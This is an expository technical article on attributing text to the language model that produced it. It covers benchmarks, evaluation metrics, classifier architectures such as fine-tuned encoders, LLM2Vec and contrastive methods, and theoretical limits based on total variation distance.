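# Identifying which language model wrote a passage: the accuracy of trained text classifiers and how well they transfer

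## The task of naming the model behind a text

Attribution is the task of working out, from a text alone, which language model produced it, or at least which family of models. Dozens of models now write fluent prose, but they differ in their usual wording, layout and punctuation, and a program trained on enough labelled samples can use those differences to pick the source from a list. In the usual formulation, set out in *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024), the list holds k known generators (models that might have produced the text), and the task is to learn a classifier, a function that maps any text to one of the labels 0, 1, …, k − 1. This formulation assumes that one generator wrote the whole text. If a model drafts an essay and a person rewrites half of it, no single label is right. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave that case to future work in *Who's Behind the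 Text?*

Binary detection is a coarser task that only determines whether a human or a machine wrote the text. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a machine learning model over 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. This estimates how much machine text there is, but not whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini produced it.

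Watermarking is another way to identify the source of a text. The model's provider slightly biases its word choices during generation, which leaves a statistical pattern that a matching test can later detect. As Ko and colleagues point out, this works only where the provider has chosen to embed a mark. A model's owner can also train it to give a distinctive response to a private trigger phrase. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, contrast such implanted signals with what they call passive attribution, which works from ordinary outputs. Passive attribution needs no cooperation from the provider, but there is no guarantee that the text contains a signal to find.

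The most common reason for attribution is accountability. If someone uses a model to write phishing messages or fake news, an investigator needs to know which model it was, not just that a machine wrote them, to find the company that could close the account. A newer reason is to detect distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), sometimes against the teacher's terms of use. A student may write like its teacher, so a classifier may attribute the student's texts to the teacher. A third reason is measurement. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025), which is mostly about generated code, cites the need of organisations that run several models at once to verify compliance and track misuse. A researcher with a large sample of webpages might also want to know what share of the text came from each developer's models.

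The acceptable error rate depends heavily on which of these uses the classifier is for. Someone estimating market shares can use a classifier that mislabels a fifth of Claude's texts as GPT's, as long as the error rate is known and stable, because they can correct the totals. That correction doesn't help with an accusation about a single text, because it doesn't show whether that text was mislabeled.

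The methods come from authorship attribution, a much older field that Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, trace back to Mendenhall in 1887 and to Mosteller and Wallace in 1963. Uchendu, Le and Lee, in *Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship*, observe that for most of the field's history the candidate authors were all people. In 2017 *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution* applied its tools to machine-generated Latin. Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020) gave the task its present form in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*. They gave the titles of 1,066 news articles to eight generators, then tried to tell apart nine sources, the eight generators and the human journalists. Their best method, a set of decision trees using features of style, reached an average F1 of 0.90 (F1, defined below,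 runs from 0 to 1). Some of the generators were easy to identify. XLM, for example, averaged four sentences per 441-word article. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TuringBench*, expanded the task to 19 generators and about 200,000 articles, of which 168,612 remained after cleaning, and their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.81. La Cava and Tagarelli, in *OpenTuringBench*, later added texts on new subjects and texts from models absent from training.

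### What "which model" can mean

The model behind a text can be identified by family, version or size. If a product review was generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then "Llama", "Llama 3.1" and "the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, not the 8-billion one" all correctly identify the model. A person who wants to complain to the developer needs only the family, but a company checking that a contractor used the approved release needs the version.

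*AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written code, defines a family as a group of models that share an architecture and a training philosophy but differ in size, capabilities or specialisation. It groups models this way on the grounds that keeping a separate label for each one becomes infeasible as their number grows. Ko and colleagues also attribute texts to families, and they define a family to include future releases, so the correct label for a text from next year's GPT already exists.

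The meaning of "family" varies between papers. Ko and colleagues call Claude a family. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic the lab, Claude Opus the family and Claude Opus 5.5 the exact model, and they score every answer at all three levels. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the level. In one set of answers, a prompted chatbot with no list of candidates named the right lab for 60% of texts, the right family for 41% and the exact model for 11%.

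Some studies try to distinguish more than a model's version. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, tried to recover the settings of a single news-writing model, Grover, from its output. They varied its size, how much of an article it received as a starting point, and how freely it sampled unlikely words. All of these left traces in the text. The sampling settings were generally the easiest to recover, while size was hard. Modarres and colleagues order such comparisons by how closely the candidate models are related. They start with models from different families, then compare siblings, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1 or the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3. They then compare student models with their teachers, and finally a single base model before and after light additional training.

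A benchmark can mix these levels without making it obvious. Five of TuringBench's twenty labels are variants of GPT-2 and three are sizes of Grover, so mistaking the medium GPT-2 for the large one counts as much against a classifier as mistaking it for a human journalist.

Two other questions do not fit the format of choosing a source from a list. The first is whether two texts came from the same source, even if that source is unknown, which Uchendu and colleagues treated as a separate problem. The second is whether the true source is on the list. A classifier with k labels cannot output "none of these" unless its designers add that option.

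### What changes between training and test

Suppose a classifier is trained to name the model family behind a text. Its training data are news articles, encyclopedia entries, academic writing and product reviews written by one release each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The test conditions below differ in what was missing from that training data.

| Condition | Example of a test text | Right answer |
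|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | A new product review from the GPT release used in training | GPT |
| Domain shift | A patent text from that same release | GPT |
| Version shift | A product review from a later GPT release | GPT |
| Both shifts at once | A patent text from a later GPT release | GPT |
| Model absent from training | A product review from DeepSeek | None of these |

The example follows MAABench, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues that covers every row but the last. MAABench has four releases from each model family. The training texts come from the oldest release, and the other three provide the version shift. Patents and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, are the unfamiliar domains.

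All five model families received the same prompts, which keeps topic from becoming a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. If only Claude had written about football, for example, a classifier could learn to treat the word "goalkeeper" as evidence of Claude and then mislabel football articles by other models. However, the domain-shift texts also came from a different kind of instruction, which gave the model a persona to write in, so a drop in accuracy on them can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

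Researchers call a test closed-set when every text comes from a model on the classifier's list, and open-set when some do not. The same text can fall under either heading, depending on whether the classifier must name the model's family or its exact release. For the later GPT release in the table, naming the family is a closed-set problem because "GPT" is on the list, but naming the exact release is an open-set problem because that release is missing from the list.

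A plain five-way classifier will always mislabel the DeepSeek review because DeepSeek is not one of its five models. The usual remedy is to have the classifier withhold a label when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Raising the threshold keeps more DeepSeek reviews from being attributed to one of the five models, but it also makes the classifier reject more texts from those models. Shetty and colleagues test for this with ten models, holding out one at a time, training on the other nine and averaging the results over the ten rounds. They argue that attribution in practice is often open-set. Modarres and colleagues note that most published work is closed-set, and closed-set tests don't measure how a classifier handles texts from models it wasn't trained on.

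### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label, and it means little without the chance level. Blind guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common models, 20% with five, and 5% with TuringBench's twenty labels. A lower accuracy can therefore be the better result. Tay and colleagues' best classifier picked the right one of three Grover sizes 43.7% of the time, about 1.3 times the chance level of 33.3%. On a test with five sampling settings, the best accuracy was 40.5%, about twice the chance level of 20%.

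Accuracy also flatters a classifier when some models are more common than others. Take 100 texts, 60 from GPT and 10 from each of the other four families, and a useless classifier that outputs "GPT" every time. Its accuracy is 60%. Macro-F1 exposes it. For each family, precision is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, recall is the share of the family's texts that get the label, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

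F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT, precision is 0.6 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75. For the other four families, F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the five F1 scores, 0.75 / 5 = 0.15. When every model contributes the same number of texts, as in MAABench, accuracy and macro-F1 are usually close.

F1 can also change with the mix of texts. Uchendu and colleagues tested whether two texts had the same source. Their best F1 was 0.98 when matching pairs made up half the data and 0.79 when they made up 11%.

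Work on binary detection tends to use AUROC instead. A detector gives each text a score, with higher scores meaning more machine-like. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human one, so scoring texts at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in five of the six machine–human pairs, all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

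AUROC is calculated from a detector's scores without choosing a threshold, so it doesn't measure how accurate the detector is at a particular cutoff. If every human text scored 0.6 and every machine text 0.8, the AUROC would be 1.0, the maximum, but a detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would still label every human text as machine-written.

Ko and colleagues report accuracy for attribution and AUROC for detection on the same benchmark, but the two figures are not directly comparable. An AUROC of 0.80 and a five-way accuracy of 80% have different chance levels. Accuracy also requires the classifier to commit to one label per text, whereas AUROC measures only how well its scores rank the texts. And in attribution, the true model must score higher than every rival at once, so pairwise results alone do not determine accuracy. Suppose the true model scores higher than each rival, taken separately,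 on 90% of texts. With four rivals, accuracy would be 90% if the failures all fell on the same tenth of the texts, but 60% if they fell on four separate tenths.

Scores for telling humans from machines and scores for attribution are not comparable just because they use the same measure. In TuringBench, the classifier RoBERTa averaged an F1 of 0.83 on the first task and 0.81 on the second, but the test articles for the first had been cut to half their length to make it harder, while the attribution test used whole articles and twenty labels. A single test that includes both kinds of distinction is more informative. Tay and colleagues added human-written articles as an extra class alongside Grover's various settings. Their classifier separated out the human articles with more than 90% accuracy and had most of its remaining trouble telling one machine's output from another's.

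## How the classifiers work

Most attribution classifiers have two parts. An encoder, usually a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), turns a text into an embedding, and a decision rule uses the embedding to predict which model wrote the text. The main designs differ in which parts they train and in their training objective.

### From a passage to a name

Suppose a classifier must decide whether GPT, Claude or Gemini wrote a very short product review, "Overall, it works". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This review has four: "Overall", the comma, "it" and "works". The tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, so it builds rarer words from several pieces. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) lists vocabularies of 30,522 tokens for BERT and 50,265 for RoBERTa, two widely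 used encoders. Tokenisation can discard evidence. The "uncased" BERT tested in that paper converts all text to lower case, so the classifier can't use a model's capitalisation habits.

Encoders also have a length limit, which for BERT is 512 tokens. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first 512 tokens of each text. Shetty and colleagues split their machine-written books, which average 49,000 words, into chunks for the encoders they tested.

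The encoder starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT's base version. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "works" in this review differs from the vector for "works" in "the works of Shakespeare". Each of BERT's vectors holds 768 numbers, but this example uses two, with made-up final vectors of (4, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) for the four tokens.

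Pooling combines these vectors into one embedding for the whole text. The simplest method is to average them, which gives (2, 1). BERT classifiers often use the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text instead, because attention has already mixed information from the whole passage into it.

Next, a linear layer computes a score for each model. It holds a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ for each model k, and the score for an embedding h is

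sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With all the biases at zero and the weights below, the review gets these results:

| Model | Weights | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Claude | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| Gemini | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The classifier outputs the name with the highest probability, GPT.

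The weights come from training on labelled texts. The cross-entropy loss for a text is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true source. For the review, the loss is 0.41 if GPT wrote it, 1.41 if Claude did and 2.41 if Gemini did. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a model's score is pₖ − 1 for the true source and pₖ for every other model. If Claude wrote the review, the slopes are 0.665 for GPT, −0.755 for Claude and 0.090 for Gemini, so moving the scores against these slopes lowers GPT's and raises Claude's. One update of the weights with a step size of 0.1 raises Claude's probability on this review from 0.245 to 0.388. Training repeats this over thousands of texts, and the weights settle where the average loss is lowest.

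A plain classifier always picks a model from its list because softmax gives the three listed models positive probabilities that add up to 1. At least one probability is therefore a third or more, and the classifier attributes the text to the model with the highest. Suppose DeepSeek, which isn't on the list, writes a review whose embedding is (4, 2), in the same direction as the first review's but twice as far from the origin. The scores are 4, 2 and 0, and GPT's probability is 0.87, higher than it was for the first review. With a rejection threshold of 0.8, the classifier would reject the first review and attribute DeepSeek's to GPT.

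Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of −98, −99 and −100. A text that fits none of the three models can therefore get the same probabilities as one that fits GPT well.

### Frozen embeddings

The design that takes the least compute to train keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the decision rule. Baidya and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small off-the-shelf encoder that turns any text into an embedding of 384 numbers. They gave the embeddings to three standard classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, and a random forest of 200 decision trees. These were trained to distinguish human text from machine text, but the same setup can be used for attribution if the labels are model names.

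Logistic regression with several labels uses the linear layer, softmax and cross-entropy described above. For five models, it learns 5 × 384 weights and 5 biases, or 1,925 numbers. Nothing else changes during training, so each text needs encoding only once, and retraining the classifier to add a new model takes little compute.

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the training texts closest to the boundary affect its position. Baidya and colleagues used a version that measures the similarity of two embeddings x and x′ as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This allows the boundary to curve. Because a support vector machine separates only two classes, attribution among more than two models requires several of them. A common method is to train one for each pair of models (ten for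 five models) and choose the model with the most votes.

### Why off-the-shelf embeddings group texts by subject

A drawback of frozen embeddings is that they were trained for another purpose. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of embedding models as encoding the semantic content of text, for uses such as search and clustering. For search, two reviews of the same phone should have similar embeddings even when GPT wrote one and Claude the other, whereas for attribution those embeddings should be far apart.

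Shetty and colleagues plotted the books in their benchmark using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which they reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours close. The books clustered by genre. The researchers then plotted the books using TRACE, their statistical fingerprint, which records how a small language model's uncertainty about the next word changes from token to token. With TRACE, the books clustered by the model that generated them, across genres.

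This doesn't mean that the embeddings contain no information about style. A flattened plot mostly shows the differences that decide which texts are neighbours, and a classifier can use much smaller ones. Imagine an embedding of two numbers, in which the first mostly reflects subject and the second mostly reflects style:

| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Phone review by GPT | (10, 0.5) |
| Phone review by Claude | (10, −0.5) |
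| Recipe by GPT | (−10, 0.5) |

The two phone reviews are 1 unit apart, while GPT's review and GPT's recipe are 20 units apart. The texts therefore group by subject, and matching GPT's review to its nearest neighbour would wrongly attribute it to Claude. A linear classifier can attribute all three texts correctly by giving the first number zero weight and using the sign of the second. Real embeddings don't separate subject from style this cleanly, so a linear layer can recover only part of the difference between models, and nothing that the encoder discarded.

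### Fine-tuning the encoder

Fine-tuning trains the encoder along with the linear layer. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the pooling step and into the encoder's layers, so each update changes the token vectors as well as the linear layer's weights. In the example above, this could increase the differences between texts in the style number and reduce those in the subject number until texts by the same model were close together.

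Almost all of the classifier's parameters (adjustable numbers) are in the encoder. BERT's base version has about 110 million, and a five-way linear layer on top of it adds 3,845. The encoder already gained general language skills in pretraining, by learning to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, so fine-tuning adjusts its parameters in small steps. Baidya and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a single pass through the training data.

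RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. DeBERTa-v3, with about 184 million parameters, gives each token two vectors, one for its content and one for its relative position. In pretraining, it learned to spot which words in a passage another network had replaced. It is also harder to train, and Baidya and colleagues had to run it at full numerical precision because its updates became too small for faster low-precision arithmetic to represent.

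Training with cross-entropy reinforces shortcuts as readily as real differences of style, and when the encoder is fine-tuned, those shortcuts can change it too. Ko and colleagues argue that predicting the source directly makes classifiers prone to this problem, so their method, ATLAS, learns the text distribution of each model family and compares likelihoods.

### Turning a text generator into an encoder

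Modern language models are much larger than BERT and its relatives and have learned from far more text, but they make poor encoders without modification. They are decoders, transformers that predict each token from the ones before it, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for the first word of a review therefore contains nothing about the rest of the review.

LLM2Vec, a method from BehnamGhader and colleagues, converts a text-generating model into a text encoder. The first step is to let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so that its vector can draw on the whole text. Without further training, this usually makes the vectors worse, because the model never learned to use later tokens. The average score of Meta's Llama 3 8B on a benchmark of 56 embedding datasets fell from 44.0 to 30.6, though Mistral 7B's rose from 42.5 to 46.9.

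In the second step, the model learns to use its new attention. The researchers hide some of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The prediction for a hidden token comes from the vector of the token just before it, as in ordinary text generation, so the task stays close to what the model already does. This step raised Llama 3's score to 48.8.

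The third step trains the pooled embedding with a method called SimCSE. Each sentence goes through the model twice, with a different random set of internal values switched off each time (dropout), which gives two slightly different embeddings. Training pulls these together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other sentences. Llama 3's score rose to 56.2. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the second step took 100 minutes and the third took three hours on a single graphics processor.

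None of the steps in LLM2Vec uses information about who wrote a text. SimCSE trains the encoder to tell sentences apart, which is usually easiest to do by topic. LLM2Vec therefore produces another general-purpose embedding, and attribution still requires fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues built a classifier by averaging the token vectors from the encoder LLM2Vec and adding a linear layer on top. They trained it on 10,000 texts from each language model, with one label per model. They fine-tuned smaller encoders such as BERT in full, but for LLM2Vec they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A layer with weight matrix W then uses W + cBA, where c is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. Sun and colleagues gave B and A an inner dimension of 16, so adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8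 million. LLM2Vec was the most accurate of the five encoders they compared.

### Classifying by similarity

A classifier can also identify the model by comparing embeddings, without a linear layer. Contrastive training adjusts the encoder so that texts from the same model have similar embeddings. Its loss compares texts with each other instead of comparing a prediction with a label. The classifier then labels a new text according to the embeddings closest to its own. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

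Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, treat each language model as an author and arrange the authors in something like a family tree. A text should be most similar to other texts by the same model, then to texts by that company's other models, then to texts by any other language model, and least similar to human writing. For a text q, their basic loss is

L = −log [ exp(S⁺/τ) / ( exp(S⁺/τ) + Σ exp(S(q, n)/τ) ) ]

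Here S⁺ is the average similarity between q and a set of texts it should resemble (the positives). The sum runs over the texts n that q should resemble less (the negatives), and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.1, the average similarity to the positives is 0.8, and there are two negatives with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.128, and nearly all of it comes from the negative at 0.6. If training lowers that similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.008. Removing the negative at 0.1 instead would hardly change the loss. So training concentrates on the texts that are easiest to confuse with the positives, such as those from a closely related model.

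A text from one version of GPT contributes three of these losses:

- The positives are texts from the same version, and everything else is a negative.
- The positives are texts from OpenAI's other models, and the negatives are texts from other companies' models and from people.
- The positives are texts from other companies' models, and the negatives are human texts.

Each human text contributes a single loss, with human texts as positives and machine texts as negatives. This loss is counted three times to keep the balance. Guo and colleagues also add a cross-entropy loss for distinguishing human from machine text.

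Some classifiers use an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. After training, they store the embeddings of all the training texts. To attribute a new text, they find the K stored embeddings most similar to its own and choose the model that wrote the most of those K texts, a method called K-nearest neighbours. If K is 5 and the neighbours are three texts by GPT and two by Claude, the answer is GPT. Adding a new model requires no further training, only encoding and storing some labelled samples of its writing. However, because the encoder never trained on the new model's texts, they will form a separate group only if the embeddings happen to capture what makes them distinctive.

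Guo and colleagues compared the vote with a trained classification layer. Average recall (the mean of the shares of human and machine texts labelled correctly) was 96.2% with the vote and 93.2% with the layer. The test covered binary detection, so it doesn't establish that voting is better for attribution.

In plots of the embeddings, texts from different sources were mixed together before fine-tuning and formed separate clusters afterwards. Contrastive training reduces differences of subject in the embedding more directly than cross-entropy training with a linear layer does. Cross-entropy can leave large differences of subject in the embedding as long as the linear layer gives them no weight. The contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, which depends on every number in the embedding, so if the embeddings of GPT's recipes and GPT's phone reviews point in different directions, the loss stays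 high until training brings them together.

OTBDetector, by La Cava and Tagarelli, has a simpler loss and a simpler decision rule. Its encoder is Longformer, which they chose because many of their texts exceed BERT's 512-token limit. Training works on triplets: an anchor text a, a positive p from the same source and a negative n from a different one. The loss for each triplet is

L = max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + λ, 0 )

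where d is the distance between two embeddings and λ is a margin. Say the positive is at a distance of 0.3, the negative at 0.5, and the margin is 0.4. The negative is farther away than the positive, as it should be, but only by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. Once the negative is at 0.7 or beyond, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect on training.

OTBDetector averages each source's training embeddings into one centroid, then assigns a text to the source whose centroid is most similar to the text's embedding. It needs to store only eight vectors, one for each of its seven models and one for the human class, whereas nearest-neighbour voting on the same benchmark would store more than 264,000. The drawback is that one average has to represent everything a model writes. If GPT's news articles and essays formed two clusters on either side of Claude's texts, GPT's centroid would fall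 among Claude's texts. Nearest-neighbour voting would still work, because each text would have neighbours from its own cluster.

La Cava and Tagarelli measured how well the training had separated the sources. On validation texts, the average cosine similarity was 0.975 between texts from the same source and −0.128 between texts from different sources. When they trained the same design only to tell human from machine, the average similarity between human and machine texts was −0.824. Most of the difference between −0.128 and −0.824 comes from the number of classes. Two classes can point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1, but the lowest average similarity that eight directions can have is −1/7, or about −0.143. The attribution embeddings were therefore nearly as far apart as eight classes can be.

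Both rules share softmax's limitation, since every text has a nearest centroid and nearest neighbours, however distant. But they preserve how close the text is to them, which softmax discards. A similarity of 0.2 to the closest centroid suggests that the text resembles nothing in the training data, and a designer can set a threshold on that similarity.

### Training on detection and attribution together

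Attribution classifiers that might receive human writing usually treat "human" as one more label. Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Birds with One Stone* that this mixes an easy task, telling human writing from model writing, with a hard one, telling models apart. They trained one classifier to separate ChatGPT's essays from human essays and another to separate ChatGPT's from those of GPT4All, another chatbot. The first classifier's loss dropped quickly and levelled off. The second's fell more slowly and fluctuated more. When they plotted the embeddings from a classifier trained on all the sources, the human essays formed their own cluster, while many of the models' essays overlapped.

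Their design, DA-MTL, gives one encoder two linear layers. The detection layer produces a single score s, and a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), turns it into the probability that a machine wrote the text. The attribution layer is the familiar linear layer with softmax over the candidate models. Each layer has its own cross-entropy loss, and the encoder learns from both:

L = 0.5 × L(detection) + 0.5 × L(attribution)

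If the detection layer gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on a machine-written text and the attribution layer gives the right model 0.5, the two losses are 0.105 and 0.693. The total loss is their average, 0.399, and attribution accounts for 87% of it. Because detection is easier, its loss shrinks early in training, and after that the encoder is adjusted mostly to reduce the attribution loss.

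Rao and colleagues expected each task to help the other. They thought that learning the fine differences between models would enrich the embedding, and that human text would keep the encoder from overfitting to quirks of the machine-written samples. Because two tasks can also pull an encoder in conflicting directions, they tried a standard technique for removing such conflicts. They left it out because it barely improved the results and needed much more time and memory.

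Compared with training the same encoders the usual way, with "human" as one more label, DA-MTL raised the average F1 over nine datasets by between 1.6% and 2.7%, depending on the encoder. The gains are small, and the paper's listed settings include only one random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference, though all four encoders improved.

The second layer adds only a few thousand parameters, but each pass through the training data takes about twice as long. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, reached its best result in 3 passes instead of 11, so its total training time still fell by almost half. On one dataset, XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, needed 4 passes to match the result it reached in 8 without the second layer, so its total training time was about the same.

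## What theory says about the limits of attribution

If GPT and Claude both answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", no classifier can identify which of them wrote the answer. A classifier could in principle perfectly separate two models that never produce the same text. Between these extremes, the best possible accuracy falls as the models' outputs overlap more.

### The best possible accuracy for two models

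Call the models P and Q, and let P(s) be the probability that P produces text s in response to a prompt from some fixed collection. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of texts. It is 0 for identical models and 1 for models with no texts in common. If each model wrote half of the texts, the best possible accuracy is

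(1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

If a passage is equally likely to come from model P or model Q, a classifier attributes every text in some set A to P and all other texts to Q. It is right about P's texts with probability P(A) and about Q's with probability 1 − Q(A), so its accuracy is ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)). The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is, by definition, the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, so no classifier can be more accurate than ½ + ½TV. The best classifier reaches this limit by attributing each text to the model more likely to produce it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent result, known as Le Cam's lemma, that the two error rates always add up to at least 1 − TV.

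Suppose the only evidence is the first word of a reply:

| First word | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance is 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 65%. The classifier attributes "Certainly" to P and "Yes" to Q, and has to guess when the word is "Sure".

The formula also gives a lower bound on the distance, since any classifier with accuracy a, whatever its design, shows that the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 99.3% on two models would imply a distance of at least 0.986, apart from sampling error in the test. But low accuracy doesn't show that two models write alike, because the classifier may be bad. On the in-distribution test of MAABench, a classifier using a single statistic got 44% of texts right, while Ko and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders got more than 99% of the same texts right.

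The implied distance applies only to the prompts in the test. If half the prompts asked for one-word facts that both models know, the distance could be at most 0.5 and the accuracy at most 75%. A large distance also does not mean that the models have very different styles. Two otherwise identical models would have a distance of 1 if one ended every text with an emoji that the other never used, and deleting the emoji would reduce the distance to 0.

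With more than two models, a single similar pair limits overall accuracy. If K models are equally common and two of them are separated by a total variation distance of TV, no classifier's accuracy can exceed (K − 1 + TV) / K. With five models, two of them indistinguishable, the limit is 80%, even if the other three are always identified correctly.

### How length helps

A longer text gives the classifier more evidence. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, another measure of overlap, makes it possible to estimate how much:

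BC(P, Q) = Σ √(P(s) Q(s))

Let P(s) and Q(s) be the probabilities that two language models assign to a text s. Their Bhattacharyya coefficient is BC = Σ√(P(s)Q(s)), summed over all texts. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no overlap. If each model is equally likely to have written the text, the best classifier's error rate is half the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of P(s) and Q(s). The smaller of two probabilities is never more than the square root of their product, so the error rate is at most ½BC.

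If the tokens in a text are independent, their probabilities multiply, and so do their coefficients. When each token has a coefficient of b, the error rate for n tokens is at most ½bⁿ.

A per-token coefficient of 0.99 corresponds to a modest difference, such as when each token is one of two words and P picks the first word 50% of the time while Q picks it 64% of the time. In this example, a classifier that sees one token can be at most 57% accurate. The upper bound on the error rate is ½ × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.30, at 50 tokens and about 0.07 at 200. The best classifier's actual error rates are lower, at about 0.16 and 0.02.

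*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves a similar result for a practical test of whether a text came from an organisation's approved models or from a known set of prohibited ones. Both of the test's error rates fall exponentially as the text gets longer. The paper also shows that for some pairs of models, no test can make both error rates fall faster than exponentially.

Tokens in real text are not independent. After "the United States of", both models will almost certainly write "America", so that token doesn't help identify the source. Suppose only one token in four involves a real choice. A 200-token text then contains 50 choices, and the bound is 0.30 instead of 0.07.

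The bound doesn't require independence, though. It still holds if the models keep differing as the text goes on, so that after every possible opening, their probabilities for the next token have a coefficient of 0.99 or less. Chakraborty and colleagues handle dependence by dividing the samples into groups that are independent of each other. The number of samples needed rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence within them.

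The independence assumption also ignores influences that affect a whole text. If a user tells GPT to write in short, flat sentences and this makes it resemble Claude, every sentence will count as evidence for Claude. A classifier that wasn't trained on GPT text written under such an instruction will become more confident in the wrong answer as the text gets longer.

### The dispute over detecting machine text

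In 2023, two groups drew opposite conclusions about binary detection from this mathematics. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed

½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the distance between human and machine text. At a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.68. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89.

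The theorem implies that detection will get harder only if more advanced models write more like people, as Sadasivan and colleagues assume. They tested this assumption on small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and on four sizes of GPT-2, for which they merged the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the distance computable. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. This is fairly weak evidence about today's chatbots, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people rate highly, which may move them away from ordinary human writing.

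Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it, because a detector often has more than one sample. If the distance for one sample is δ, then for n independent samples from the same source it is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). A distance of 0.1 limits AUROC to about 0.6 for one sample, but with 600 samples the distance is at least 0.90. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence would have raised AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up may have helped.

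The two results are compatible. An investigator looking at a suspected bot account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher may have one essay. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers the teacher's case and concludes that if some students write like the AI, a detector given a single text can reduce false accusations only by missing more machine-written work.

Both theorems apply to any two distributions, so they cover distinguishing GPT from Claude as well as humans from machines. Extra samples also help with attribution, provided they all come from the same model. This condition fails when the samples come from an account whose owner switches between models.

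The prediction that detection will get harder applies less directly to attribution, since developers don't usually train their models to imitate a rival's, except in distillation. But two models that both write almost exactly like people must also write like each other. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so if each model is within 0.1 of human text, they are at most 0.2 apart, and attribution can be at most 60% accurate. If two models are 0.986 apart, at least one of them must be 0.493 or more from human text written for the same prompts, and an ideal detector would be at least 74.6% accurate on that model. Successful attribution is therefore evidence that detection is possible for at least one of the models.

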